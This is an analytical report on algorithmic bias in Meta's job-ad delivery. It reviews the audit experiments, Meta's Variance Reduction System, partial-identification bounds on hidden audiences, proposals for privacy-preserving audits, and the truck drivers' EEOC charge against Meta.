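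People who travel between the two states introduce some error, but such travel was probably rare, since fewer than 1% of impressions fell outside both states. Ali and colleagues had used media regions within North Carolina instead, and about 10% of their impressions fell outside the chosen regions.

Ali and colleagues reversed their lists for housing ads but not for job ads, so all the White voters who could see their job ads lived around Raleigh and Wilmington, and all the Black voters lived elsewhere in the state. In the most extreme case, their lumber ads reached an audience estimated to be 72% White, but part of that skew could reflect greater interest in lumber jobs around Raleigh and Wilmington. The gender figures don't have this problem, because Facebook reported gender directly.

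### Changing only the person in the picture

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the person pictured in an ad affects its delivery, which Ali and colleagues' job ads had left unclear. They bought 100 stock photographs, five for each combination of two genders, two races and five age groups from child to elderly, and put each one in the same ad for a career guide. Ads picturing Black people reached an audience that was 73.8% Black, compared with 56.3% for ads picturing White people.

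Photographs of different people also differ in clothing, lighting and expression. To reduce these differences, the researchers used an image generator to create five faces, each in 20 versions that varied in apparent age, gender and race. The control was imperfect because making a face look female also tended to broaden its smile. The effect of apparent race on delivery was similar for the generated faces and real photographs, so clothing or background is unlikely to have caused it.

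They then tested job ads in May 2022. For each of the 11 jobs that Ali and colleagues had advertised, they placed an adult face on a background related to the work. They made four versions, showing a Black or White man or woman, and used a statistical model to separate the effect of the face from the effect of the job. The table gives the change in the audience when the picture shows a Black person instead of a White person, or a woman instead of a man:

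| Ads | Change in Black share of audience | Change in women's share of audience |
|---|---|---|
| Career guide, photographs, all ages | +18.1 points | −2.6 points (not significant) |
| Career guide, photographs, younger users | +25.3 points | +7.8 points |
| Career guide, generated faces, younger users | +23.4 points | +13.8 points |
| Job ads, generated faces | +10.5 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |

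The racial effect appears every time, although it is smaller in job ads, where it averaged 14.1 points when the pictures showed women and 7.0 points when they showed men. The gender effect is much less consistent, partly because men over 55 received a disproportionate number of the ads picturing younger women. Facebook delivered photographs of teenage girls to an audience that was 56.6% male.

Nagaraj Rao and Korolova's comparison of images with targeting depends on the delivery system showing pictures of men mainly to men. In Kaplan and colleagues' job ads, replacing a man with a woman made no detectable difference to women's share of the audience, which is a serious problem for inferring a male audience from pictures of men. The experiment was small, with 88 ads and about 22,000 impressions, so it could have missed a modest effect or one confined to certain jobs. But it doesn't support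 using the number of men pictured in truck ads to measure how many men saw them.

The haulage company's ad may well have reached mostly men whoever it pictured. Facebook delivered ads for lumber jobs mainly to men in the 2019 experiments, and the audience for the truck ad near Durham was 94% men. The job seems to affect the gender of the audience far more than the person pictured does. If so, replacing the man at the wheel with a woman would change the message to those who see the ad, but few more women might see it.

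### What the lumber example proves

Nagaraj Rao and Korolova connect image counts to audiences with an example from Kaplan and colleagues' lumber ads. The ad showing a White man reached an audience that was 72% White and 28% Black. The same ad with a Black man reached an audience that was 45% White and 55% Black. They imagine an employer running 100 such ads, 51 with White men and 49 with Black men. If every ad has the same number of viewers, the White share of the total audience is:

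0.51 × 72% + 0.49 × 45% = 58.77%

The Black share is 41.23%, about 17.5 points below the White share. The two researchers attribute this gap to the delivery algorithm amplifying a 2-point difference in the images. But they acknowledge in a footnote that an employer with 50 ads of each kind would reach an audience that was 58.5% White, which is already a 17-point gap. The imbalance in the images therefore adds only about half a point.

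More generally, the White share of the audience is 45% plus 27 percentage points multiplied by the fraction of ads showing White men:

| Ads showing White men | White share of audience | White share minus Black share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | −10 points |
| 50 of 100 | 58.5% | 17 points |
| 51 of 100 | 58.77% | 17.5 points |
| 2 of 3 | 63% | 26 points |
| All | 72% | 44 points |

In a set of 100 ads, each one that shows a White man instead of a Black man raises the White share of the audience by 0.27 percentage points. The effect on the audience is therefore smaller than the imbalance in the images, and it becomes substantial only when the employer strongly favors one group. Picturing only White men instead of an even mix would raise the White share from 58.5% to 72%. To reach equal numbers of White and Black viewers, the employer would need to show Black men in more than four-fifths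 of its ads.

The 17 points that remain with balanced images must have another source. It is most likely the lumber job itself, because the other ads in the experiment reached a very different audience. Across all 11 jobs, ads picturing White men reached an audience that was 57% Black on average, and ads picturing Black men reached one that was 64% Black. At these averages, an employer with 51 ads picturing White men and 49 picturing Black men would reach an audience about 60% Black. The gap would be in the opposite direction, even though slightly more of the ads pictured White men.

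The effect in the lumber ads was also unusually large. Changing the man's race moved the Black share by 27 points, nearly four times the average of 7 points for pictures of men. Each version of a job ad averaged only about 500 impressions, and an example picked from many pairs is likely to show a larger effect than a typical one. At the average effect, replacing an even mix with pictures of White men alone would raise the White share by 3.5 points, instead of the 13.5 points implied by the lumber ads.

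The example shows that, if delivery works as it did for these ads, an employer with balanced pictures can still have an unbalanced audience, and that consistently picturing people of one race can shift the audience considerably. It does not prove that the delivery system turns a trivial imbalance into a large one. Because the figures concern race, they give no way to estimate the share of male viewers from the 83% of large truck advertisers' images that show men.

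### Whether the effects carry over to other ads

An employer's ad differs from a researcher's in ways known to affect delivery, including the choice of objective. When Imana and colleagues asked Facebook in 2021 to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking conversions, the gender gaps shrank for all three kinds of job, but seven of the nine runs still showed a significant skew. An employer who optimizes for applications may therefore have a more skewed audience than one who optimizes for reach, and the library does not show which objective a US job ad used.

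The effect of an image also depends on the audience. In Ali and colleagues' experiment with transparent pictures, the gap between "masculine" and "feminine" images was about 4 points when they targeted random lists of phone numbers, and roughly 15 when they opened the ads to all US adults. They suggest that a larger pool gives the system more freedom to find people it predicts will be interested. Most experiments on race use uploaded lists of voters, so they could understate the effect for a nationwide employer or overstate it for a small firm whose ad is open only to people near its depot.

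Kaplan and colleagues spent between $2 and $3.50 on each ad and stopped after 24 hours, while an employer may spend thousands of dollars over several weeks, during which the system learns from the responses. The larger budget and longer run could strengthen an initial skew if the favored group clicks more, or weaken it once the ad has reached the people who are cheapest to reach. Employers also use group photographs, videos and several images at once, which a test of single faces does not cover.

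There is also evidence of skewed audiences in real campaigns. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted to reach women and men equally. In data from April to November 2024, the ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had classified as male. This evidence is valuable because the agency designed the campaign to serve the public rather than to test an algorithm.

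But these were search ads, which appear when someone types particular words, so the result provides little evidence about images. The agency also compared its audience with the state's population rather than with the people searching for business advice. If more men than women ran such searches, the audience would have been mostly male even if Google had treated every searcher alike. Google could not assign a gender to some users, and any estimate of women's share depends on how many of them there were.

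The direction of the racial effect thus generalizes more easily than its size. Kaplan and colleagues found it with photographs and generated faces, in two age ranges and in most of their pairs of job ads. They also found similar trends after controlling for the poverty rate in users' ZIP codes. A reader of the library could reasonably expect an otherwise identical ad picturing a Black worker to have had a larger Black audience in 2022. Predictions about the size of the difference, or about an ad running in 2026, are much less secure, partly because Meta has since changed the delivery system.

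### What the Variance Reduction System changed

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) was supposed to remove the kind of difference these experiments measured. If it worked perfectly, changing the person pictured in an ad would no longer change the racial or gender mix of the ad's impressions. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain what the system equalizes and report the first independent test of it in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

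Each group is measured against its "eligible ratio", its share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days. This gives more weight to people who see more ads. If women are half the haulage company's eligible audience but receive 60% of the impressions, the system aims to give them 60% of the truck ad's impressions. "Variance" is half the sum, across all groups, of the absolute differences between this ratio and the group's share of the ad's own impressions. If women receive only 45% of the truck ad's impressions, the differences are 15 points for women and 15 for men, so the variance is 15%, the share of impressions that would have to move from men to women to match the eligible ratio.

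Meta's settlement with the Justice Department set targets for housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions. The variance had to be 10% or less for gender in 91.7% of those ads and for race in 81%. Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. The targets did not cover age, so meeting them would not have shown that older people had an equal chance of seeing an ad.

Because the agreement counts impressions rather than people, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no gender variance if the eligible audience were half men and half women, although 100 times as many men had seen it. The targets also count small and large ads equally. Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 US political ads from Meta's library and calculated that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could have met the 81% target while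 leaving most impressions uncorrected, though the calculation doesn't show that it did.

The researchers needed pairs of identical ads with only one ad in each pair under VRS. They could not run a housing ad without declaring it, so they used ads for other things, such as a hair product and golf, and labeled one copy of each as housing, which placed it under VRS according to Meta's rules. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure gender, with a budget of $20 per ad.

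VRS worked well for race in ads labeled as housing. Without it, the racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 of them. There was less to correct for gender, because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs. The researchers could not see the true eligible ratio and estimated it from the average audience of the ads under VRS, which builds in an assumption that the system hits its target. The raw audiences are more direct evidence, and for the hair product they also show what happened under other labels:

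| Label on the hair product ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |

The housing label lowered the Black share by nearly 20 points, and the employment label by only about 5. Meta had extended VRS to job and credit ads voluntarily, so the legal targets did not apply to them. Meta may have tolerated a larger variance for these ads or corrected fewer of them. The comparison used one ad and three audiences, and the ad was for a hair product, not a job. The two copies went to different people so that the copies would not compete with each other, but competition from other advertisers could have differed. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that VRS had balanced the audiences of job ads.

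Across all 36 pairs, the ads under VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the ad less, which confirms Upturn's warning that the system could close a gap without helping anyone. Dividing the budget between separate campaigns for each group reached more people at a lower cost than VRS did. An employer cannot simply copy this method, because Meta does not let job advertisers target by gender.

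When comparing these experiments with ads in the library, it matters whether VRS was applied to the ads. Ali et al., Imana et al. and Kaplan et al. all ran their job ads before VRS existed. According to Nagaraj Rao and Korolova, VRS covered only housing ads in January 2023, so the truck and nurse ads they collected that month ran without it. Corpus and Koenecke date the rollout to 2024, which may refer to its later extension to other ads. In their June 2026 paper, they describe VRS as still operating.

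Court oversight was due to end that month, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept VRS running since. Advertisers receive no report of its adjustments, and the library has no field for them. A researcher who finds a job ad from late 2026 therefore cannot tell from its entry whether VRS influenced who saw it. Researchers could run new paired ads to test whether the label "employment" still changes an ad's audience, but they would have to repeat the test whenever Meta changed the system.

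## How far the hidden audience can be bounded

A researcher who cannot see an employer's audience can still work out which audiences are possible. If an employer runs n ads, men's share of all the impressions is:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each a is men's share of one ad's impressions, and each w is that ad's share of the employer's total impressions, so the weights add up to 1. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova used this formula for their lumber example, with equal weights and with audience figures from Kaplan and colleagues' experiment. For an ordinary US job ad, Meta's library contains neither the weights nor the audience figures. A can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and ten pictures of men could have been shown only to women.

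### What assumptions add to the data

Economists call a quantity partially identified when data and assumptions confine it to a range without fixing its value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes this problem from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. An identification problem remains however large the sample. The hidden audience is an identification problem. Collecting 10,000 ads instead of ten would improve a count of the men in the pictures, but each extra ad would add an unknown weight and an unknown audience.

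The simplest bounds require no assumptions about the missing data. Suppose the haulage company disclosed the audiences of ads that make up 80% of its impressions, and 70% of those impressions went to men. The other 20% could have gone entirely to women or entirely to men. Men's share of the total is then at least 0.8 × 70%, or 56%, and at most 20 points more, or 76%. The width of the range equals the share of impressions with undisclosed audiences. In a library that shows only creatives, all the audience data are missing, so the range is 100 points wide.

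Researchers often avoid a range by assuming that data are missing at random. Here, that would mean the undisclosed audiences resemble the disclosed ones, and the answer would be exactly 70%. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment, and it would be especially doubtful if the company had chosen which audiences to disclose. He uses the term "Law of Decreasing Credibility" for the general trade-off in which stronger assumptions produce sharper but less credible conclusions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of these methods, therefore recommends starting with what can be concluded from the data alone, so that readers can see what each assumption adds.

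### Ten ads and four answers

In an invented example, the haulage company runs ten ads, nine showing a man and one showing a woman. Men receive 70% of the impressions for each of the first nine and 40% for the last. If w is the last ad's share of all impressions, then A, men's share of all impressions, is 70% minus 30w percentage points.

| Assumption about the ads' impressions | Men's share of the audience |
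|---|---|
| Each ad gets 10% | 67% |
| The ad showing a woman gets 80% | 46% |
| None | 40% to 70% |
| No ad gets more than 30% | 61% to 70% |

The same ten pictures are consistent with a mostly male audience or a mostly female one. The 67% figure is more precise than a range only because it assumes equal weights, which nothing in the library supports. Manski calls reporting such a figure without its uncertainty "incredible certitude".

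A limit of 30% per ad raises the lower bound because the ad showing a woman can then reduce the total by at most 9 points. The upper bound stays at 70%, since that ad might have received almost no impressions. The narrower range would rule out an even split between men and women, but the limit would need a source, such as the company's own account of its campaign.

The assumed audiences are also uncertain. Suppose men's share could be anywhere from 60% to 80% for the ads showing men, and from 30% to 60% for the ad showing a woman. With no information about impressions, A lies between 30% and 80%. The 30% limit on impressions raises the minimum to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51% and leaves the maximum at 80%. If the researcher assumes nothing about the ads' audiences, the range is 0 to 100% even with that limit.

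Kaplan and colleagues' job ads give little support for a 30-point gap, because changing the pictured person's gender had no detectable effect on women's share of the audience. If the picture has no effect, the weights do not matter either, since ten ads with 90% male audiences have a total audience that is 90% male, whoever the pictures show.

Manski argues that such ranges, even when wide, accurately reflect what the evidence supports, and that people who disagree about stronger assumptions can still accept them. A common objection is that the ranges are too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran came to this view after he and two colleagues proposed a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954.

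A range's usefulness for inferring discrimination depends on where the benchmark falls relative to it. The range of 51% to 80% is wide, but it would show that men were a majority of the audience and that their share was below their 91.9% share of US truck drivers. A much narrower range of 48% to 52% would leave open whether most of the audience were men.

### Why a known audience does not reveal its cause

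Now suppose that Meta published A and it was 90%. Let E be men's share of the eligible audience, and let r be the number of impressions per eligible man divided by the number per eligible woman. Then:

A ÷ (1 − A) = E ÷ (1 − E) × r

The left side is 9, and many combinations of targeting and delivery produce it:

| Men's share of the eligible audience (E) | Impressions per man, relative to impressions per woman (r) |
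|---|---|
| 50% | 9 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.47 |

In the bottom row, delivery favored women, but the employer had targeted a group with so few women that 90% of the impressions still went to men. The gender split of the impressions alone cannot determine both the gender makeup of the targeted group and the skew in delivery.

*Post-hoc Study of Climate Microtargeting on Social Media Ads with LLMs* examined US climate ads that only men or only women had seen. It described 59 as targeting women and 47 as targeting men, although Meta had supplied no targeting information for them. A gender setting would explain such audiences, but so could delivery or chance. If five people see an ad, and each is equally likely to be a man or a woman, there is about a 3% chance that all five are women. With thousands of viewers, targeting becomes a much better explanation, since even Global Witness's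 ad for mechanics reached some women.

We could determine r if we knew E, but r has several causes. Imana and colleagues (2021) list four sources of a skewed audience: the advertiser's targeting, the platform's optimization, the advertiser's chosen objective, and outside factors such as rival bids and who was online. Targeting affects E, while the other three affect r.

Even an advertiser with its own campaign data may be unable to tell why its ads reached more of one group than another. The state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke ran two Google campaigns that differed only in their bidding strategy. Among users whose gender Google had inferred, men received 55% of the impressions in the campaign that maximized clicks. They also clicked at a higher rate, which might explain the skew. In the campaign that maximized conversions, women converted at a slightly higher rate, yet delivery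 did not consistently favor them. Corpus and Koenecke concluded that they could not isolate the cause.

Platforms can face the same difficulty when they rely on impressions. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) cites an internal audit in which Twitter found that its system amplified some political content more than other content. Twitter measured amplification using impressions and could not establish the source of the difference from that measure.

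### What each additional field would settle

Spending would roughly indicate the weights. Suppose the library listed $100 to $499 for each of the nine ads showing a man and $500 to $999 for the ad showing a woman. The share of spending on the ad showing a woman would be lowest at 500 ÷ (500 + 9 × 499), or 10%, and highest at 999 ÷ (999 + 9 × 100), or 53%. If all impressions cost the same, and the assumed audiences of 70% and 40% are right, A lies between 54% and 67%. Adding the limit of 30% per ad narrows the range to 61% to 67%. Researchers who study issue ads already work with such ranges, as in *The direct democracy paradox* (2025), a study of Swiss political ads.

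However, impressions do not all cost the same. Corpus and Koenecke's agency targeted men and women separately in its clicks campaign and spent almost exactly the same on each group. Men still received 52.2% of the impressions because it cost more to show ads to women. If the ad showing a woman accounted for half of the haulage company's spending but cost 50% more per impression than the others, it would have only 40% of the impressions.

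Exact impression counts would remove the uncertainty about the weights, but not about who received the impressions. Reach is a less convenient substitute because audiences overlap. If one woman sees all ten of the haulage company's ads, adding up their reach counts her ten times. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) used reach because Meta published exact values for it but only ranges for impressions. The ads in the study had more than 5 billion unique views in total, over ten times the EU's population. This total counts each person once for every ad that reached them, so converting it into a number of distinct men and women requires knowing how much the audiences overlap.

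An audience breakdown would replace each ad's assumed audience with a measured one. Even without the weights, a researcher would know that A lies between the ads' most female and most male audiences. With the weights, the researcher could calculate A directly, except for viewers whose gender the platform does not know. If 60% of impressions go to men, 30% to women and 10% to users of unknown gender, men's true share is between 60% and 70%. Leaving out the unknown users gives 67%, which assumes that they are missing at random. Corpus and Koenecke instead simulated several possibilities, including an even split, the same split as among known users, and an outside estimate of 58% men. This is more informative than a single guess, but the results still depend on the possibilities they chose.

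A breakdown by gender and region does not reveal race. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) lists this among the obstacles to studying delivery from platforms' reports. A region's racial makeup provides some information, but often very little. Suppose a county has 1,000 Facebook users, of whom 300 are Black, and an ad reaches 400 of them. Between 0 and 300 of those viewers could be Black, or 0 to 75% of the audience. If the ad reaches 900 users, at least 200 must be Black, and the range narrows to between 22% and 33%. Manski credits the sociologists Duncan and Davis with showing in 1953 that inferring the behavior of groups from such totals is a problem of partial identification. Researchers can use voter lists to get around this problem in experiments, but not when studying an employer's ad.

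Knowing E, the share of men in the eligible audience, would make it possible to separate the effects of targeting and delivery. If men make up 75% of the eligible audience (E) and receive 90% of the impressions (A), each eligible man received on average three times as many impressions as each eligible woman. The advertiser's targeting criteria can only partly substitute for E, because an ad set to "all genders" may still target an uploaded list whose gender makeup is unknown.

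Without this field, Bär and colleagues studied more than 110,000 ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections, using data on reach, gender breakdowns, and age and gender targeting. They kept the ads that did not target either gender and controlled for country, targeted age groups, timing, and features of the text and images. Ads from populist parties still had a gap between men's and women's shares of views that was 6.2 points more favorable to men. Each extra point in men's share widens the gap by two points, so this is about 3 more men per 100 viewers.

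The researchers could not obtain data on targeting by interest, behavior, job title or location. A populist party could therefore have reached more men by targeting an interest more common among men, while leaving the gender setting neutral. The researchers suspect that delivery algorithms learned from past engagement, but acknowledge that their data cannot support causal claims about the algorithms.

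An advertiser's audience for a whole year includes the people who saw its past ads. If the haulage company's active ads account for 60% of its impressions this year, and 70% of those went to men, men's share for the whole year is between 42% and 82%. Without an archive of past ads, a researcher doesn't know the 60% either, so the active ads can't bound men's annual share. An archive that preserved only pictures would show which ads had existed, but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the audience.

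### The fields that researchers have requested

Nagaraj Rao and Korolova ask Meta to publish at least as much about job ads as it does about issue ads. Their list for the library includes:

- a complete list of employment advertisers;
- each ad's targeting criteria and budget;
- the number of people who saw the ad, by demographic group;
- aggregate figures on the people who engaged with it, also by group;
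- past as well as active ads;
- the industry of the job, and an easy way to download the images.

They want these figures for each campaign over its whole run, not combined by advertiser or by week, because combined figures could hide opposite skews. If the haulage company's ads for drivers reached 90% men and its ads for office staff reached 90% women, and both had the same number of impressions, the company's total would look balanced.

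Engagement data could help show whether an ad's content affects who responds to it, which A cannot do. Suppose two ads for driving jobs each reach 1,000 women, and 10 click on the ad picturing a man while 30 click on the ad picturing a woman. This would suggest that the picture affects who applies, even though it did not affect how many women saw the ad. The comparison would be fair only if the two groups of women were similar, which a delivery algorithm that selects likely clickers does not guarantee.

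The list omits the makeup of the eligible audience, so an outsider who had every item on it could still struggle to tell whether a skew in who saw an ad came from the employer's uploaded list of people or from Meta's delivery. It also omits the campaign's objective, although the two researchers name the lack of that information as a limit on their own study.

Publishing more detailed statistics may conflict with users' privacy and advertisers' business interests, as Imana and colleagues noted in 2021. Simple cutoffs on audience size do not reliably resolve this conflict. LinkedIn withheld estimates for audiences of fewer than 300 people, but the researchers got around this by combining targeting criteria and subtracting one estimate from another. Such cutoffs can therefore hinder an honest audit, as LinkedIn's missing county figures did, without stopping someone determined to extract private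 data.

### Questioning the delivery model directly

Nagaraj Rao and Korolova think even a full library would not be enough to understand delivery. They want Meta either to stop optimizing the delivery of job ads or to let researchers examine the models that do it. For the latter, they cite a 2022 proposal by Imana and colleagues to let approved auditors query a platform's relevance estimator. On Facebook, this is the model that predicts the estimated action rate.

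To run an audit, the auditor would upload an ad and separate lists of people from each group, such as women and men with a truck-driving license. The platform would calculate a score for every person, holding temporary factors such as the time of day constant. It would then count how many people in each group received each score, add random noise to the counts and return them for the auditor to compare. Since no auction takes place, rival bids and differences in who is online cannot affect the result. The auditor could also replace a man in the ad's picture with a woman and see whether the scores change.

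The noise is there because scores can reveal private facts. A high score for an ad about disability support, for example, suggests that someone is disabled or cares for a disabled person. The proposal uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one person changes the probability of any result by at most a set factor. The cost is a larger sample. To check with 95% confidence that no score is more than 20 points likelier for one group than for another, with two groups and 100 possible scores, the auditor needs:

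(8 ÷ 0.2²) × ln(3 × 2 × 100 ÷ 0.05) = 1,879 qualified people per group

Without the noise, 450 would be enough. The researchers prove that privacy multiplies the required sample by at most 6.34, and usually by about 4. With or without privacy, a tighter tolerance requires a much larger sample. For a tolerance of 5 points instead of 20, the same formula gives about 30,000 people per group, all of whom must be qualified for the job.

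The test in this example also has a serious weakness, because it compares scores one at a time. Suppose women's scores are spread evenly from 1 to 50 and men's from 51 to 100. Every man then outscores every woman, but the two groups' chances of getting any particular score differ by only 2 percentage points, so the model passes easily. Comparing the share of each group above every possible cutoff would reveal the difference. Imana and colleagues describe that version for continuous scores, but their sample sizes are for the score-by-score test.

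Platforms also object that outsiders could learn trade secrets. Under the proposal, auditors would see noisy summaries but no code, training data or model weights. That protects most of what a competitor would want, though repeated queries could still reveal which ads the model favors. In their 2021 study, the same researchers warned that advertisers might pose as auditors to gain an advantage. They now rely on official vetting of auditors, which the EU's Digital Services Act provides for and a US bill introduced in December 2022 would require. Each query also uses up part of the privacy guarantee, and the proposal does not specify how many queries an auditor should get.

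It is harder to ensure that the platform runs the audit on the same model it uses for real ads and reports the scores truthfully. Imana and colleagues argue that legal penalties would encourage honesty, and cite what Volkswagen's emissions violations cost the company. But Volkswagen's case also shows that a large company may break the rules despite such penalties. Imana and colleagues had not tested the system on a live platform and left technical checks for cheating to future work. Paired ads could provide one such check. If the queries returned equal scores for men and women but paired ads kept reaching different audiences, the platform would have to show that something else in the auction, such as rival bids, explained the difference.

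## What published audience data for real ads add

Meta has published audience data for a small number of US job ads, so there is no need to bound their audiences. Its library gives the age and gender of viewers for issue ads, and some job ads were included in that category. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi found more than 75 of them from 2020 to 2022, and these became the main evidence in the truck drivers' charge against Meta. Unlike the ads in the experiments, they came from employers, who set their own budgets, audiences and goals.

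### Job ads that Meta classed as issue ads

Real Women in Trucking, an association of female truck drivers, filed the charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) on 1 December 2022. It acted for its members and for every other Facebook user to whom Meta had denied job ads since January 2020 because of gender or age. The charge alleges that Meta's delivery system steers job ads by gender and away from older people, violating federal, state and local employment discrimination laws.

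The lawyers could look back over three years because the library keeps issue ads after they stop running. Some of the ads were obviously linked to politics or a social cause, such as one for election canvassers and one for an assistant at an environmental group. Others were for landscapers, painters and home care aides, and the lawyers acknowledge that some job ads become issue ads by mistake. The table shows eight of the ads. According to the charge, all except Portland's were open to people of every gender aged 18 and over.

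| Job advertised | Gender of viewers | Viewers aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, Durham and Raleigh | 94% men, 5% women | 11% |
| Fleet mechanic, Chicago | Over 99% men | 9% |
| Solar panel installer | 1% women | 3% |
| Entry-level firefighter | 14% women | 10% |
| Engineer, Portland Bureau of Transportation | 85% men, 15% women | Excluded |
| Hospitality and food service, health care facility | 83% women, 17% men | 13% |
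| Administrative assistant, school | 2% men | 6% |
| Nurse, correctional institutions | 22% men | 18% |

The lawyers took their comparison figures from Facebook's tool for advertisers in October 2022. Women made up 52% of US Facebook users and 54.6% of the 41 million whom Facebook classed as interested in job hunting. People aged 55 and over made up 23% of US users and 29% of the group interested in job hunting.

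Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi observe that men still receive a modest share of the ads that go mainly to women, while women receive almost none of the ads that go mainly to men. Their examples support this. Of the ads the charge describes individually, 26 were for particular jobs and open to all adults. The median share of women was 5% in the 13 that went mostly to men, and the median share of men was 15% in the 13 that went mostly to women. Older people received a small share of both kinds of ad.

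The employer restricted the audience for the Portland ad, and its delivery was also skewed. In September 2022 the city's transportation bureau advertised for engineers and limited the audience to people aged 25 to 54, three years after Meta promised to block such limits on job ads. Meta showed the ad between 30,000 and 35,000 times, then took it down for breaking an advertising policy it did not specify. The lawyers suspect that Meta recognized it as a job ad only after running it.

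The Portland ad's targeting included people aged 45 to 54, but they made up 4% of its viewers, compared with over 29% of Facebook's job hunters aged 25 to 54. The employer's age limit can't explain the gap, because the comparison leaves out everyone the employer excluded. If the eligible audience had the same age mix as those job hunters, a person aged 45 to 54 was about a tenth as likely to see the ad as a younger eligible person.

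Two more ads from that month had upper age limits. Sacramento Area Youth Speaks excluded people over 64 from an ad for teaching artists, and Poder Latinx excluded people over 54 from an ad for several jobs. The library labeled both as issue ads but not as employment ads. The advertisers had probably not declared them as job ads, and Meta's software had missed them although both contained the word "hiring".

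### What 75 ads can represent

On 21 November 2022, Facebook was running more than 34,000 employment ads that contained the word "hiring". The ads in the charge would have made up about 0.2% of that total, even if all of them had been included. A random sample that small could still be informative, but this one was filtered twice.

Meta's classification was the first filter on which job ads the lawyers could see. Public bodies, campaign groups and companies that mentioned a social issue in their recruitment ads were probably overrepresented as a result. Ads that avoided the targeting rules may have been too. An employer who declares a job ad only as an issue ad can avoid the age restrictions, at least until Meta notices, and the same declaration makes the ad's audience public. Age limits could therefore be more common among the ads the lawyers could see than among job ads in general.

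The lawyers then chose which ads to present. They report that most of the job ads they found had significant disparities, but the charge's exhibit contains only ads with skewed delivery, grouped by whether they favored men or women. To judge how common the skew was, a reader needs to know how many balanced ads the lawyers left out. For example, 75 skewed ads would be 75% of the total if they examined 100 job ads, but 7.5% if they examined 1,000.

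The charge is much stronger evidence that such audiences occur than of how often they occur. One real ad for mechanics with an audience over 99% male proves that Meta delivered an ad that way. The lawyers' choice of ads can't explain why Global Witness found the same pattern for mechanics, since it had decided which jobs to advertise before it knew who would see the ads. The charge also shows that employers' own campaigns can be as skewed as the researchers' cheap, one-day tests.

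### Whether employers could have caused the skew

The lawyers argue that Meta, not the employers, was responsible for most of the imbalance. Since December 2019, advertisers who declared a job ad had been able to narrow its audience using only several hundred interests, instead of tens of thousands. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi looked up the gender mix of 13 interests related to employment, such as "job fair" and "shift work", and found that women's share ranged from 49% to 58%. Women's share was 51% for construction, 49% for landscaping and 41% for trucks. An employer who had chosen any of these interests would have had an eligible audience far more balanced than the people who saw the ads in the charge.

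They also cite a Facebook help page that listed age and gender among the factors the company could use to decide which ads to show someone. The page matters because the audience figures alone can't establish whether Facebook's predictions or rival bids caused a skew.

The comparison with job hunters is weaker than the comparison with interests, because the 54.6% figure is national and an employer need not have targeted job hunters at all. How much this matters can be worked out by trying different eligible audiences for the Durham truck ad. The last column shows how likely an eligible man would have been to see the ad, relative to an eligible woman:

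| Assumed eligible audience | Men, among men and women | Man's chance relative to woman's |
|---|---|---|
| People interested in job hunting | 45% | 23 times |
| People interested in trucks | 59% | 13 times |
| People with the same gender mix as US truck drivers | 92% | 1.7 times |
| An uploaded list of past applicants, 95% men | 95% | Equal |

Either of the first two rows implies a very large skew in delivery, so the choice between them makes little difference to the conclusion. The last two rows are a more serious challenge to it. Advertisers could still upload their own lists of people in 2022, and a trucking company's list of past applicants might well be 95% men. The gender mix of Facebook's interest categories does not rule this out. An employer could also have combined two interests, and the published shares for trucks and job hunting do not determine how many women were interested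 in both.

Uploaded lists are a less convincing explanation for the charge as a whole. Employers in dozens of unrelated businesses would have had to upload lists nearly as unbalanced as their audiences, and most of those lists would also have had to be short of older people. Some employers also had good reason to want a wider audience. The employer behind the entry-level firefighter ad reported "very few applications so far", yet the ad's audience was 14% women. The EEOC could find out whether a list explains the imbalance for each ad by obtaining the targeting settings and any lists from Meta. The lawyers point out that Meta also holds audience breakdowns for all its other job ads and could easily provide them.

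Even an employer who knows exactly whom it uploaded may not know its eligible audience, because Meta can reach only the people it matches to accounts. To test the Variance Reduction System, Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers of men and women, but the ads' audiences were about 45% men and 55% women on average. Lists with equal numbers of Black and White people produced audiences that were 42% Black and 58% White. The researchers traced both gaps to uneven matching. An outsider who knew that such a list was balanced would wrongly attribute the difference to delivery. But an error of five or eight points is very small compared with the figures in the charge.

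Another weakness of the age comparison is that older people might use Facebook less often than younger people, and so have fewer chances to see any ad. This could account for part of the shortfall, but usage would have to differ greatly to explain all of it for the mechanic ad. People aged 55 and over were 29% of job hunters but 9% of the ad's viewers, so an older job hunter was about a quarter as likely as a younger one to see it.

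### Meta's response and the state of the charge

Meta said it was reviewing the charge and that its new ad delivery system was in testing, and called fairness in ads "an industry-wide challenge", according to Insurance Journal's *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* (2022). In the reported statement, Meta did not dispute the audience figures, which had come from its own library.

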